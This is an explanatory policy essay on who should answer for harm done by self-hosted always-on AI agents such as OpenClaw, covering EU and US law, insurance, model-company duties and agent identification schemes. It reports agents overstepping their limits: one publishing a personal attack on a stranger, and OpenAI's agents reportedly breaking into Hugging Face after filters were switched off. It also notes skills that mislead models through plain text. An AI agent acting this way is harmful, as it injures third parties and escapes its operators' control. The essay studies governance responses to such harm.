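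Even the broader reading would do little for a victim. Most of the Act's demanding duties concern high-risk uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring. For a general assistant, the main consequence would be Article 50(1), which requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The Act doesn't provide compensation for a defamed person, and the European Commission withdrew its separate proposal for an AI liability directive in 2025. National civil law still applies to private operators, but they escape the Act's duties to prevent harm.

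The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts processing by a natural person in a purely personal or household activity (Article 2(2)(c)). This would normally cover an agent that sorts family email or sends invitations to friends, but the EU's Court of Justice has read the exemption narrowly in cases decided under the GDPR's predecessor. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the court held that it did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about fellow volunteers on a web page, because anyone on the internet could read them. In *Ryneš* (2014), the court held that it did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the public street.

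The operator of an agent that researches a stranger and publishes the result would therefore probably lose the GDPR exemption, even if the project was a hobby. The victim could then seek compensation under Article 82, provided that the GDPR applied in the operator's location and that the operator counted as a controller, the person who determines the purposes and means of the processing. An operator who gave the agent a blog and told it to find its own subjects could deny having chosen any purpose that involved the victim, but that defence looks weak. So a hobbyist could be exempt under the AI Act and still be liable under the GDPR.

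### Operators who cannot pay or cannot be found

A liability rule changes behaviour only if the people it covers expect to pay. In a 1986 article, the economist Steven Shavell analysed the "judgment-proof problem", in which people whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause take too little care because they can lose no more than they own. An operator who expects to stay anonymous has another reason to take little care.

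Suppose, for example, that an agent has a 2% chance of causing $200,000 of harm over a year, and a $500 precaution would cut that chance to 1%. The precaution would prevent $2,000 of expected harm (1% of $200,000), four times its cost. But if the operator owns only $20,000 and a victim has a one-in-four chance of tracing them, the precaution would save the operator an expected $50 (1% of $20,000, multiplied by one quarter). An operator who considers only the money will therefore not spend the $500.

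| Operator's situation | What the $500 precaution saves the operator |
|---|---|
| Can pay $200,000, always traced | $2,000 |
| Can pay $200,000, traced one time in four | $500 |
| Has $20,000, always traced | $200 |
| Has $20,000, traced one time in four | $50 |

In this example, better tracing alone would not be enough for the poorer operator, who would still save only $200. Greater wealth alone would also do little, since a rich operator with the same chance of going untraced would break even. Courts could in theory multiply damages by four to make up for the cases that victims never trace, but a person with $20,000 could not pay the multiplied sum either.

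The figures assume strict liability. A negligence rule gives a somewhat stronger incentive, because an operator who takes the required precaution owes nothing even if the harm occurs. The poorer operator would then save the whole expected payment of $100 instead of half of it, which is still far below $500. Conscience, reputation and fear of a lawsuit will lead many people to take more care than these figures imply. The example describes the operators a liability rule most needs to influence, who may be a minority.

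### Insurance and minimum standards

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer where people can easily cause more harm than they can pay for, as with cars. If every operator carried $200,000 of cover, a victim who traced the operator would receive full compensation. An insurer that could check for the precaution would also offer a discount for taking it. If victims traced the operator in one case in four, the precaution would lower the insurer's expected payments by $500, and a discount of that size would just cover the precaution's cost. If they traced the operator in half of cases, the discount could rise to $1,000, which is more than the precaution costs.

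The insurer has to be able to check how an agent is set up. If it can't tell a sandboxed agent from one with access to everything, it must charge both operators the same, and an insured operator then has even less reason to spend the $500. Agent software could report its settings to the insurer, but an operator who controls the machine could alter the report.

Few of the riskiest operators would buy this insurance voluntarily. In the example, a fair premium for an operator who skips the precaution would be $1,000, while the operator's own expected loss is only $100. Most of the premium would cover compensation that the operator could otherwise avoid paying. The insurance would therefore have to be compulsory, which would be harder to enforce than for cars because a computer running an agent at home has nothing like a number plate to identify it.

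Minimum standards of care can be enforced before anyone is hurt. A rule could require approval for public posts or ban running an agent with unrestricted access to the machine, with a fine for breaking it. The operator in the example needs another $450 of incentive to take the precaution. If inspectors caught one violator in 20, a $9,000 fine would provide that incentive, and this operator could pay it. The fine can be much smaller than the harm because inspectors catch people who have not yet caused any. But inspectors would need a lawful way to learn what runs on private computers, and the AI Act's exemption shows that European legislators were unwilling to place most such duties on private users.

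Criminal penalties can deter someone with no money, which may be one attraction of the Hawley–Murphy approach. But they can't be imposed on an operator nobody can find. Criminal law also usually requires proof of a guilty state of mind, which is hard to establish when the operator never looked at what the agent was doing.

### The proposal to give agents a corporate form

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for a reliable link between an AI system's action and the human behind it. They compare it to the rules that make banks identify their customers. Without that link, they argue, a court cannot begin to assess whether a person was negligent. They expect operators to resist such a link, since anyone who might be sued would prefer that their agents be hard to trace.

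Their solution is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, owned by humans and run by AI systems. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name, and its human owners would have to register. The A-corp would hold a secret digital key, and the law would recognise an action as the company's only if it was signed with that key or with a limited permission derived from it. One AI process might get permission to read network settings, and another to spend up to $100. After an accident, an investigator could trace the signatures back to the company and then to its owner.

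Arbel and colleagues doubt that operator liability is enough, even when the operator is rich and easy to find, so their proposal goes beyond finding operators. An employer cannot watch every employee all the time, so employees also face legal penalties for wrongs they commit. Operators cannot watch their agents all the time either, because checking every decision would cost more than the agent is worth. The article's second aim, "thick identity", is to sort AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can give each unit its own incentives. An A-corp that loses a lawsuit loses money that its AI managers need for computing power. The managers would therefore have a reason to avoid harm and to share control only with systems that have the same goals.

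Arbel and colleagues offer an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, but their wider claim about companies of AI systems rests on economic reasoning. An OpenClaw agent is a difficult case for that claim because a court judgment would affect the agent's later decisions only if a record of the judgment reached the agent's memory files and the model took it into account.

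The A-corp could also make the judgment-proof problem worse, because Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners would normally risk only what they put into the company. Suppose the operator from the earlier example puts $1,000 into an A-corp and registration makes tracing certain. The precaution now saves $10 (1% of $1,000), compared with $50 for the anonymous operator. The company would need $50,000 at stake before the precaution paid for itself.

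Under the proposal, owners would remain personally liable for their own negligence, and courts could disregard the company and reach the owner's assets if the company had too little money for its activities. Limited liability would also encourage people to register, and the article accepts that legislators could remove it if it worked badly. These answers help against an owner with assets, but the proposal still needs a minimum amount of capital or compulsory insurance to deal with an owner who has only $20,000.

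Voluntary registration would miss the cases that matter most here. Businesses might refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but a person it defames has no such choice. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require agents that act publicly to be registered, and to require businesses and platforms to check their credentials. An agent using an ordinary human account would present no credentials, so the platform would first have to recognise it as an agent.

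In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing agents. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all held legal personality, but it worked through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp would have a registered human owner, but AI managers would make its daily decisions. A court could make the owner pay up to the limit, but the owner might know no more about why the agent acted than MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to know.

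## The view that model companies and software makers should answer

Liability does little to change the behaviour of an operator who has $20,000 and whom victims can rarely trace. A second view is therefore that organisations with more money, a public address and influence over many agents should answer for what the agents do. These organisations are model companies, maintainers of agent software, and the marketplaces that distribute skills, and each group has different powers.

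The case is strongest for model companies. A few of them train the models behind a very large number of agents. A company that also runs its model for customers receives the text of every request and can close a customer's account. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should place losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A model company can spread the cost of one precaution over all its customers. Suppose 100,000 always-on agents use the same model, and each has a 2% chance of causing $200,000 of harm over a year. If the company could halve that chance with $10 million of training and filters, it would spend $100 per agent to prevent $2,000 of expected harm. The operator in the earlier example had to spend $500 for the same result.

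Liability for the harm that remained would cost the company another $2,000 per agent each year, or about $167 a month. The company would pass much of that on to customers, and careful operators would pay as much as careless ones unless the company could tell them apart. The victim would also have to show whose model the agent used. Outsiders never learned which models MJ Rathbun ran on, so Shambaugh didn't know which model company or which operator to sue.

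### How model companies have used their power

Anthropic's rules show how much a model company can demand. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), the current version of which took effect on 12 November, applies to everyone who submits inputs to its services, including developers who pay by the amount they use and people who reach Claude through a cloud company. A Safeguards Team monitors use, and if Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or limit or end their access. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of prohibited uses specific to agents, such as tracking people's movements or online activity without notice or consent.

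Anthropic does detect some harmful use. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms that used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. These were organised operations, and a single careless agent that publishes one false accusation would leave much less for a monitoring team to notice.

Anthropic's consumer terms also make account holders responsible for all activity under their account. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a law firm note, warns that a business with a chatbot built on Claude may be exposed to the behaviour of its own users. None of this gives an injured third party a right to make Anthropic act.

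The best-known measures against OpenClaw users had little to do with safety. In February 2026 Google suspended many of them from Antigravity, its AI programming platform. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* explains that they had signed in through an OpenClaw plug-in to use Google's Gemini models at a subsidised price. Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind blamed a massive increase in "malicious usage" that had degraded the service for other customers, and said that Google had to shut off access quickly, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). He also mentioned a way for people who had not known the rule to regain access. Business Today (2026) also referred to alleged harmful or abusive activity, but Mohan's explanation was about the load on the service and unintended use of the product.

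Reports differ on how far the suspensions went. PiunikaWeb reported that users lost their entire Google accounts, including YouTube. The blogger DeepakNess, in *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw*, noted Mohan's statement that Google had blocked access only to Antigravity, but linked to a post that contradicted it. If the reports of wider suspensions are right, a person could lose their email because of how they connected an agent. That is a reason to be cautious about any law that would push such companies to suspend customers more readily.

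Anthropic restricted how operators could pay to use Claude through OpenClaw, but did not announce any bans. From 4 April, Claude subscriptions no longer covered this use, so operators had to buy extra usage or pay through an access key. The company's email to customers, quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), cited an "outsized strain on our systems". Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, cited capacity and "engineering constraints", according to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy charging extra for third-party use* (2026). Anthropic offered refunds, and Cherny contributed code that made OpenClaw cheaper to run.

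The cost problem was real. An hourly heartbeat that sends around 100,000 tokens of conversation uses 2.4 million tokens a day, even if the agent does nothing else. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, the heartbeat alone would cost $216 a month, more than Anthropic's $200 subscription, although reusing stored text can cut the bill considerably. The Next Web (2026) put the cost of a full day's autonomous work at $1,000 to $5,000. At the same price, even $1,000 would buy more than 330 million tokens, so the estimate can describe only very heavy use.

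Competition may also have played a part. VentureBeat noted that Google acted about a week after Steinberger moved to OpenAI, Google's main rival. Steinberger called Google's bans "draconian" and accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features before locking out open source. Neither company cited competition as a reason, but both sell products that compete with self-hosted agents. A legal duty to police those agents would give such companies a publicly acceptable reason to exclude them.

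Anthropic's position has since become harder to follow. On 15 June it paused a further planned change and said third-party apps still drew on subscription limits, according to *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). But in July the programmer Junaid reported in *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) that another agent tool, Pi, displayed a warning that such use cost extra. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still forbids outside developers from routing requests through subscription logins on their users' behalf, and reserves the company's right to enforce the rule without notice.

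These measures show that a model company can cut off many OpenClaw users within days. They did not make the agents safer, because an operator who paid Anthropic for access in the approved way could keep running the same agent with the same instructions and permissions.

### What OpenClaw's maintainers leave to the operator

OpenClaw's maintainers write the defaults, but their manual leaves most safety decisions to the operator, including who may message the agent, where it may act and what it can reach. The manual's security guidance assumes one trusted operator per gateway and warns that no setup is perfectly secure. It also advises operators to treat other people's skills as untrusted code and read them before use. In early 2026 the setup program described the software as a hobby project and asked new users to confirm that they understood the risk.

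The MIT licence goes further, supplying the software "as is" and disclaiming liability for any damage that results from its use. But like a company's contract terms, it can't bind an injured stranger. The stranger would still find it hard to show that the maintainers owed them a duty of care, and that a default setting caused the harm when the operator could have changed it.

The maintainers can reasonably reply that they neither see nor control anyone's agent, but their choices affect more agents than any one operator's do. When they rewrote the standard heartbeat prompt in 2026 to stop agents reviving old tasks, they changed the behaviour of every agent whose operator had kept the default and installed the update. Drawing on American experience, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt warn in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that risk management suffers when software suppliers pass it to users who lack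 practical control. OpenClaw's operators have that control in principle, but many lack the maintainers' knowledge of how to use it.

A duty on maintainers could be quite narrow. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, which summarises a working paper by nine co-authors, Smith argues that a prompt telling an agent not to delete files is not a security control, and that the limit has to be outside the model. By that standard, the line in OpenClaw's persona template about checking before public actions is weak protection. A gateway that held every public post for approval, unless the operator switched the setting off, would be much stronger.

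### How ClawHub vets skills

ClawHub has less control over an agent than the maintainers do, but it can inspect the skills it distributes. Under its rules from early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. After the malicious campaigns of that winter, the project added automatic scans by VirusTotal, Google's malware-checking service. ClawHub approved skills if the scan found nothing wrong, attached warnings to those that looked suspicious, blocked downloads of those that appeared malicious, and repeated the scans daily. It also hid a skill once more than three users had reported it, and moderators could then restore or delete it.

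These rules don't require anyone to read a skill before it is published. The project conceded that scanning would miss some attacks, because a skill can mislead a model with ordinary sentences that contain no malicious code. Human review would catch more, but it would be slow and expensive for a free marketplace. Stricter vetting might also drive authors to Git repositories, which ClawHub does not check.

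European law already places a limited duty on such a marketplace. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service is generally not liable for illegal material it stores for others until it learns of the material, and then it must act promptly. That rule works for a skill that steals passwords, because ClawHub can remove the skill after a report. It doesn't help much when an agent uses a legitimate email skill to harass somebody, since the skill works as its author intended.

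### The EU AI Act and the many-hands problem

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, as well as on deployers and providers of AI systems. Its demanding rules for high-risk systems, which include continuous risk management, do not apply yet. In June 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

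A general assistant might count as high-risk even if nobody designed it for a high-risk use. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from the European Commission, published in May, that treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if such a use remains feasible and foreseeable. OpenClaw, for example, could sort job applications as easily as email. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but not high-risk ones. OpenClaw may not count as an AI system under the Act at all, because the gateway does nothing intelligent until the operator connects a model.

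Companies whose models are capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk must already assess and reduce that risk, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. The code names four risks that every such company must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires companies to test models connected to tools, which is closer to how an OpenClaw agent works. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) observe in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that only model providers must address deliberate misuse, while agent providers have general cybersecurity duties. However, the thresholds are high, and one agent's attack on one person would probably not count as a systemic risk.

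Gardhouse and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "many-hands problem". Several parties shape what an agent does, and each has only part of the knowledge and control needed to prevent harm. The model company understands its model but can't foresee every set of tools and permissions it will be given, and the operator, who knows the setting, depends on what the company discloses. The Act expects each party to rely on information from the one before it, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt it will be detailed or timely enough to manage an agent.

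Makers of an agent's tools are the hardest to fit into the Act because they often provide neither a model nor an AI system. The Act relies mainly on requiring contracts between them and the providers of high-risk systems. This requirement does not cover tools published under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose models. Many skills would therefore be exempt, even though a skill may determine whether an agent can spend money or publish a post.

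The Act also gives victims no right to sue under it. Enforcement depends on national authorities and the EU's AI Office, which had 125 staff in late 2025 and covers much more than agents. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that one central body pool the information companies already report. This might reveal problems no single company can see, but the body would still learn little about an agent that runs on a private computer and whose operator has nothing to report.

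### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closer to what an injured stranger needs. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

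The directive also partly addresses the many-hands problem. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A business can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that someone else's conduct contributed. A model company with a defective product therefore couldn't avoid liability by blaming a careless operator, though it could try to recover part of the money from the operator afterwards.

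The directive does not cover the kind of harm that always-on agents usually cause. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally. If an agent wiped a stranger's family photographs, the loss could qualify. A false accusation of fraud would not qualify by itself, nor would the loss of money that an agent took from a bank account. In a case like Shambaugh's, the directive would help only if the attack had caused a recognised psychological injury, and the victim would still have to prove that the model was defective.

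The directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption probably covers OpenClaw when an operator downloads it free from the foundation, although its corporate donors make this open to dispute. It doesn't cover a product that a business builds with the code and supplies commercially. If Microsoft sold an agent based on OpenClaw, Microsoft could be liable for a defect in the volunteers' code, but the volunteers would not be. This puts the cost on a company that can test the code and buy insurance, but leaves nobody liable under the directive for a defect in the free version.

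### A draft American law and the lawsuit against OpenAI

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described the draft in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

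Its liability rule is very close to this view. For always-on agents, the rule's effect would depend largely on whether an action counts as the model's when an operator chose the permissions and wrote the instructions. A broad reading would make the company liable for an attack like MJ Rathbun's even if the operator had removed every safeguard. A narrow reading would let companies argue in each case that the operator's choices, not the model, produced the result.

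A pending lawsuit tests a simpler situation. On 29 September 2026 the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco after the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The suit's central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It relies on California's computer crime law and on the new section of the Civil Code that bars a defendant from blaming an AI system's autonomy (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

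LASST alleges that OpenAI switched off filters against harmful cyber activity and then supervised its agents poorly, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. LASST wants a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and require safer development practices. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

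LASST must first show that it has standing to sue, because Hugging Face has not joined the case. LASST argues that it had to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public about the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), so the claim is plausible, though OpenAI can dispute whether the incident forced LASST to spend anything.

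Even a complete victory would settle little about self-hosted agents. OpenAI both developed the models and ran the agents, so the court would not have to decide what a model company owes when a customer runs them. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. The case could still influence later ones. If a court found that switching off filters was careless, the victim of a customer's agent could argue that never building them was also careless.

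### What a model company can tell from the text

The main objection to holding model companies responsible is that they see only text, while the harm happens elsewhere. A company doesn't know whether the recipient of an email consented, and it may be unable to tell whether the email's claims are true or whether the gateway sent it. The same request could come from a newspaper's fact-checker or a stalker.

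The objection is weaker for an always-on agent, because the gateway normally returns the result of each action to the model. The company that serves the model may therefore receive the stranger's web pages, the draft and the confirmation that the post is online. That is more context than it gets from most chatbot conversations, and it would often be enough to recognise harassment or an attempted break-in. But it would rarely reveal that a plausible accusation was false, or that hundreds of other agents were writing to the same person through other companies' models.

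Using that information also reduces the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. An agent that sorts email sends messages to the model from friends, patients or clients who never chose to deal with a model company. If the company had to pay for everything it failed to notice, it would have a strong incentive to read and keep more of these messages. Anthropic offers some organisations the option of having no data retained, which protects confidentiality but leaves less evidence after an accident.

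### Operators who change models

An operator can also leave a company that enforces its rules. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that after Anthropic's restriction in April, Steinberger pointed out that OpenAI and several Chinese companies still supported OpenClaw, and an OpenAI employee hinted that his firm would welcome the displaced users. A company that acts alone loses customers to its rivals and may prevent no harm. Liability that applied to every company would reduce that problem, but it would not cover an open-weight model running on an operator's own computer.

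How much this matters depends on how many operators rely on hosted models, and good data are hard to find. The Decoder judged that Anthropic probably handled most of OpenClaw's traffic, citing Claude's strength and Steinberger's original choice of model, but gave no measurements. The anger over the restrictions shows that many people used hosted models, but not what share of operators they were. Running a local model that can process long conversations all day takes a powerful machine, so most operators probably depend on a company's servers for now.

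People who use an open-weight model may still depend on another company. Many people run such models through a hosting service, which receives their text and can cut them off just as a model's developer can. A law that covered only the companies that train models would miss these services. A law that covered everyone who serves a model would reach more agents, but it would include small hosts with little ability to monitor customers or pay for the harm they cause.

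Operators who intend harm or want to avoid scrutiny are the most likely to leave. Careless operators have less reason to switch, since an agent that refuses to write a personal attack can still fix code or sort email. Duties on model companies should therefore work better against neglect than against malice. If MJ Rathbun's operator told the truth, they were neglectful, although they had already spread the agent's work across several companies for privacy.

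### Duties on volunteer projects

Heavy duties could end volunteer software projects. Someone who publishes a small agent program in their spare time earns nothing from it, and cannot count its users or insure against what they do. If any user might produce a $200,000 claim, the volunteer would be sensible to stop publishing. A few large companies would then supply most agent software, and users would lose programs whose code anyone can inspect and repair.

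OpenClaw has a foundation, large donors and a technical leader who works for OpenAI, so the law could require more of it than of a lone programmer. California and New York already aim their main AI safety laws at large developers, but Gardhouse and colleagues warn that relying on size may miss capable agents from smaller ones. Someone in another country could also use the MIT licence to copy OpenClaw, remove whatever the law required and publish the result under a new name.

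A duty to ship safe defaults would avoid much of this. Maintainers would only have to write an approval step for public posts once, and they would not have to monitor anybody. Some operators would switch it off, but the gateway could record when they did, which would help a victim prove that the operator had been careless.

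## The view that every agent should be identified and registered

A safe default protects strangers only while operators leave it on, and a model company that enforces its rules can lose customers to a rival. Supporters of identification would instead start with email providers, code hosts, banks and other services, because an agent can rarely affect a stranger without going through one. Each service can require proof of who sent an agent and refuse any agent without it, even if nobody controls all the agents.

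This approach doesn't depend on which model or software the operator chose. GitHub can set conditions for opening a pull request whether the model runs on a home computer or in a company's data centre. If GitHub had required an identifier in February 2026, Shambaugh might have reached someone responsible for MJ Rathbun at once, instead of waiting six days for the operator to come forward.

Identification would also strengthen liability by making operators easier to trace. In the earlier example, tracing alone was not enough because the operator had only $20,000 to lose, so a precaution that cost $500 would save it just $200 in expected liability. But the operator could also lose its identifier, and then it could not use any service that requires one. Because the precaution cuts the risk by one percentage point, that threat would make up the missing $300 only if the operator valued access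 at $30,000 or more. Suspensions for smaller, more common breaches would have more effect, since operators would face them more often.

### From agent IDs to "traceable identity"

Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, developed much of the theory with various co-authors. Their *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) examined identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It also considered how suppliers of computing power or online tools might require these measures as a condition of access for people who run their own agents. *IDs for AI Systems*, also from 2024, proposed an identifier for each running instance, much like an aircraft's registration number. Anyone dealing with the instance could look up details such as its safety certificates, and an investigator would know whom to contact after an accident. Chan and co-authors thought identifiers were most justified for systems that can make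 payments or contact people.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats identifiers as one part of a wider set of shared systems outside the agent. These systems would also shape how agents interact and help detect and repair harm. The paper distinguishes an agent's identifier from identity binding, which a victim needs in order to sue because it ties the agent to a person or company that the law recognises.

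Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing agents. Their paper is a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Traceable identity means that every agent has a unique identifier that others can verify. Its credentials list what it may do, expire after a set time and cannot be transferred to another agent. Other parties can then check what they are dealing with, trace an action back to an agent, and intervene when the agent malfunctions.

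The companion report divides the work among several parties. Model developers would vouch for their models and signal major changes, and agent developers would build the systems that issue credentials. Deployers would renew the credentials when an agent or its model changes. Cloud platforms would tie each credential to a trusted computing environment so that a thief could not use it elsewhere.

A person who runs OpenClaw at home is both the deployer and the platform. No outside company can confirm that the computer is trustworthy, and the operator can change the model or persona file without telling whoever issued the credential. An always-on agent keeps working long after the session in which a person authorised it. Bengio and colleagues want organisations to decide in advance whether the credential then expires or needs fresh approval, but a private operator has no organisation to set that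 policy.

### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth lets automated visitors prove to a website who sent them. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, uses it to verify agents. The method builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a published internet standard.

Suppose an operator wants a coding agent to identify itself to a code host. The operator's software creates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key in a file at a standard address on a domain the operator controls, such as agent.example. No authority issues this credential. The key is tied to the operator only because publishing it there requires control of the domain.

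When the agent requests a page, the software adds three lines to the request. One gives the address of the key file. Another lists what the signature covers, including the name of the code host, and gives the signing time, an expiry time and a reference to the key. The third is the signature, a string of characters that only the private key could have produced from those details.

The code host, or Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches, has not expired and was made for this site. A copied signature therefore soon stops working and can't be used on other sites. The site must still decide whether to let the agent in and what it may do there. The basic version of the signature doesn't cover the content of a post, so the site has to keep its own record of what the agent wrote.

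An operator who suspects that someone has stolen the key replaces it in the file, but sites that saved the old file may accept the stolen key until they refresh their copy. A site can block the key or the whole domain, but only for itself. No central body can revoke the credential everywhere, and a blocked operator can buy another domain for a few dollars.

How much a site or a victim can learn from the signature depends on who runs the agent. OpenAI signs all web requests from its ChatGPT agent, as Bengio and colleagues note, so a victim can complain to a company that holds the customer's account details. A self-hosted agent's signature can be traced to a domain, but the operator may have registered it through a privacy service. In Chan's terms, such an agent has an identifier but no identity binding. The site can recognise the agent when it returns and can ban it or trust it more over time,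 but a victim still doesn't know the operator's name.

Another technique ties the agent to a person's account. An OpenClaw agent that answers a client's email may use the operator's own access, so the email provider can't easily tell the agent from the operator. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, argues that each agent should instead have a credential that separately identifies the agent and the person it acts for, and lists the agent's permissions. The provider could then let the agent read email but not send it, or cancel its access without locking the person out.

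Some agents complicate identification by starting many short-lived copies of themselves to share a task. Issuing a lasting identifier to each copy is impractical, so the copies need temporary credentials, which could refer to the original agent.

### Who uses identifiers, and what NIST is doing

Most documented users are companies that run agents or sell infrastructure for them. Google Cloud gives each agent on its Vertex platform an identity tied to the environment where it runs, and Alibaba Cloud sells a comparable service. These products can make identification routine for businesses that build their agents on a large platform, but they do little for someone running an agent on a home computer. Nobody knows how many always-on agents are running, so nobody can calculate what share sign their requests.

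Companies already have trouble managing software identities. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) puts the ratio of machine to human identities in businesses at more than 80 to 1. That figure includes access keys and automated workflows, so it doesn't measure how many AI agents have identifiers.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on common methods, but its standards are voluntary for private operators. NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. NIST's cybersecurity centre began a project on how identification, authentication and authorisation should apply to software and AI agents. In April, Kurtz and Krawiecka took that project as a sign that authoritative American standards were coming. The project would not create a national register.

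Proposals can also lapse before anyone adopts them. *Agent Identity Managenment* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, expired in May 2026.

### What China has issued

China has published a detailed design for registering agents, but most of its measures so far are advice, and the earliest dealt with security rather than identity. On 22 March 2026, the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, and the Cyber Security Association of China issued guidance on OpenClaw. According to Xinhua's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, developers* (2026), it advised ordinary users to install the software on a dedicated device, a virtual machine or a container rather than an everyday work computer. It also advised them to avoid administrator rights, keep private data away from the agent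 and install updates. It advised cloud companies to assess and harden their servers and strengthen their defences for data and outside software.

Nine days later TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published a draft practice guide for "OpenClaw class" agents. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) reports that the draft covered installation, configuration, use and removal, as well as "shadow agents" that employees run without approval. The draft addressed both individuals and organisations that deploy open-source agents, and excluded commercial systems. Unlike the British and European measures described earlier, it was aimed directly at people who run their own agents.

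TC260 issued the final guide on 1 July under a broader title that no longer mentions OpenClaw. According to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026), an agent should undergo a security assessment before use, run under strict permission controls and have all its data securely erased when it is retired. Summaries differ on whether the guide still addresses private individuals. USITO, an American technology trade group in China, mentions both individuals and organisations in *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. MLex refers to companies, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* refers to organisations. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a Hong Kong checklist based partly on the guide has separate measures for individuals. This is consistent with the guide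 covering individuals, though Hong Kong may have added those measures.

On 8 May, while TC260 was revising its guide, China's Cyberspace Administration, National Development and Reform Commission and Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a wider policy. Security was still a pressing concern because a national database had recorded 111 OpenClaw vulnerabilities between 14 and 28 April, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*.

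Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation of these implementation opinions. The opinions separate decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. The opinions don't assign particular actions to these tiers, so it is unclear whether an agent could publish a post or make a payment without asking.

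The wording on registration is tentative. The opinions call on authorities to "explore" platforms that would manage agents' digital identities and list their capabilities. People could use them to look up an agent's developer, deployment method and compliance certificates. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a call for a centralised registration platform, but the translated text sets no deadline and does not require anyone to join. Under the opinions, rules would be lighter for everyday entertainment and office work, where the government would rely on self-assessment, information reporting and platforms' own rules. Agents in sensitive sectors could face filing requirements, tests and product recalls.

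The opinions contain no start date. Some summaries say they took effect on 15 July, but that is the date for separate rules on human-like AI services, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms.

The standards series Agent Interconnection (GB/Z 185-2026) contains the detailed design for registration. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reported on 26 June that the market regulator had released the series that day. However, Han Kun Law Offices' list of new regulations, *新法规目录* (2026), shows that it was issued and took effect on 22 May.

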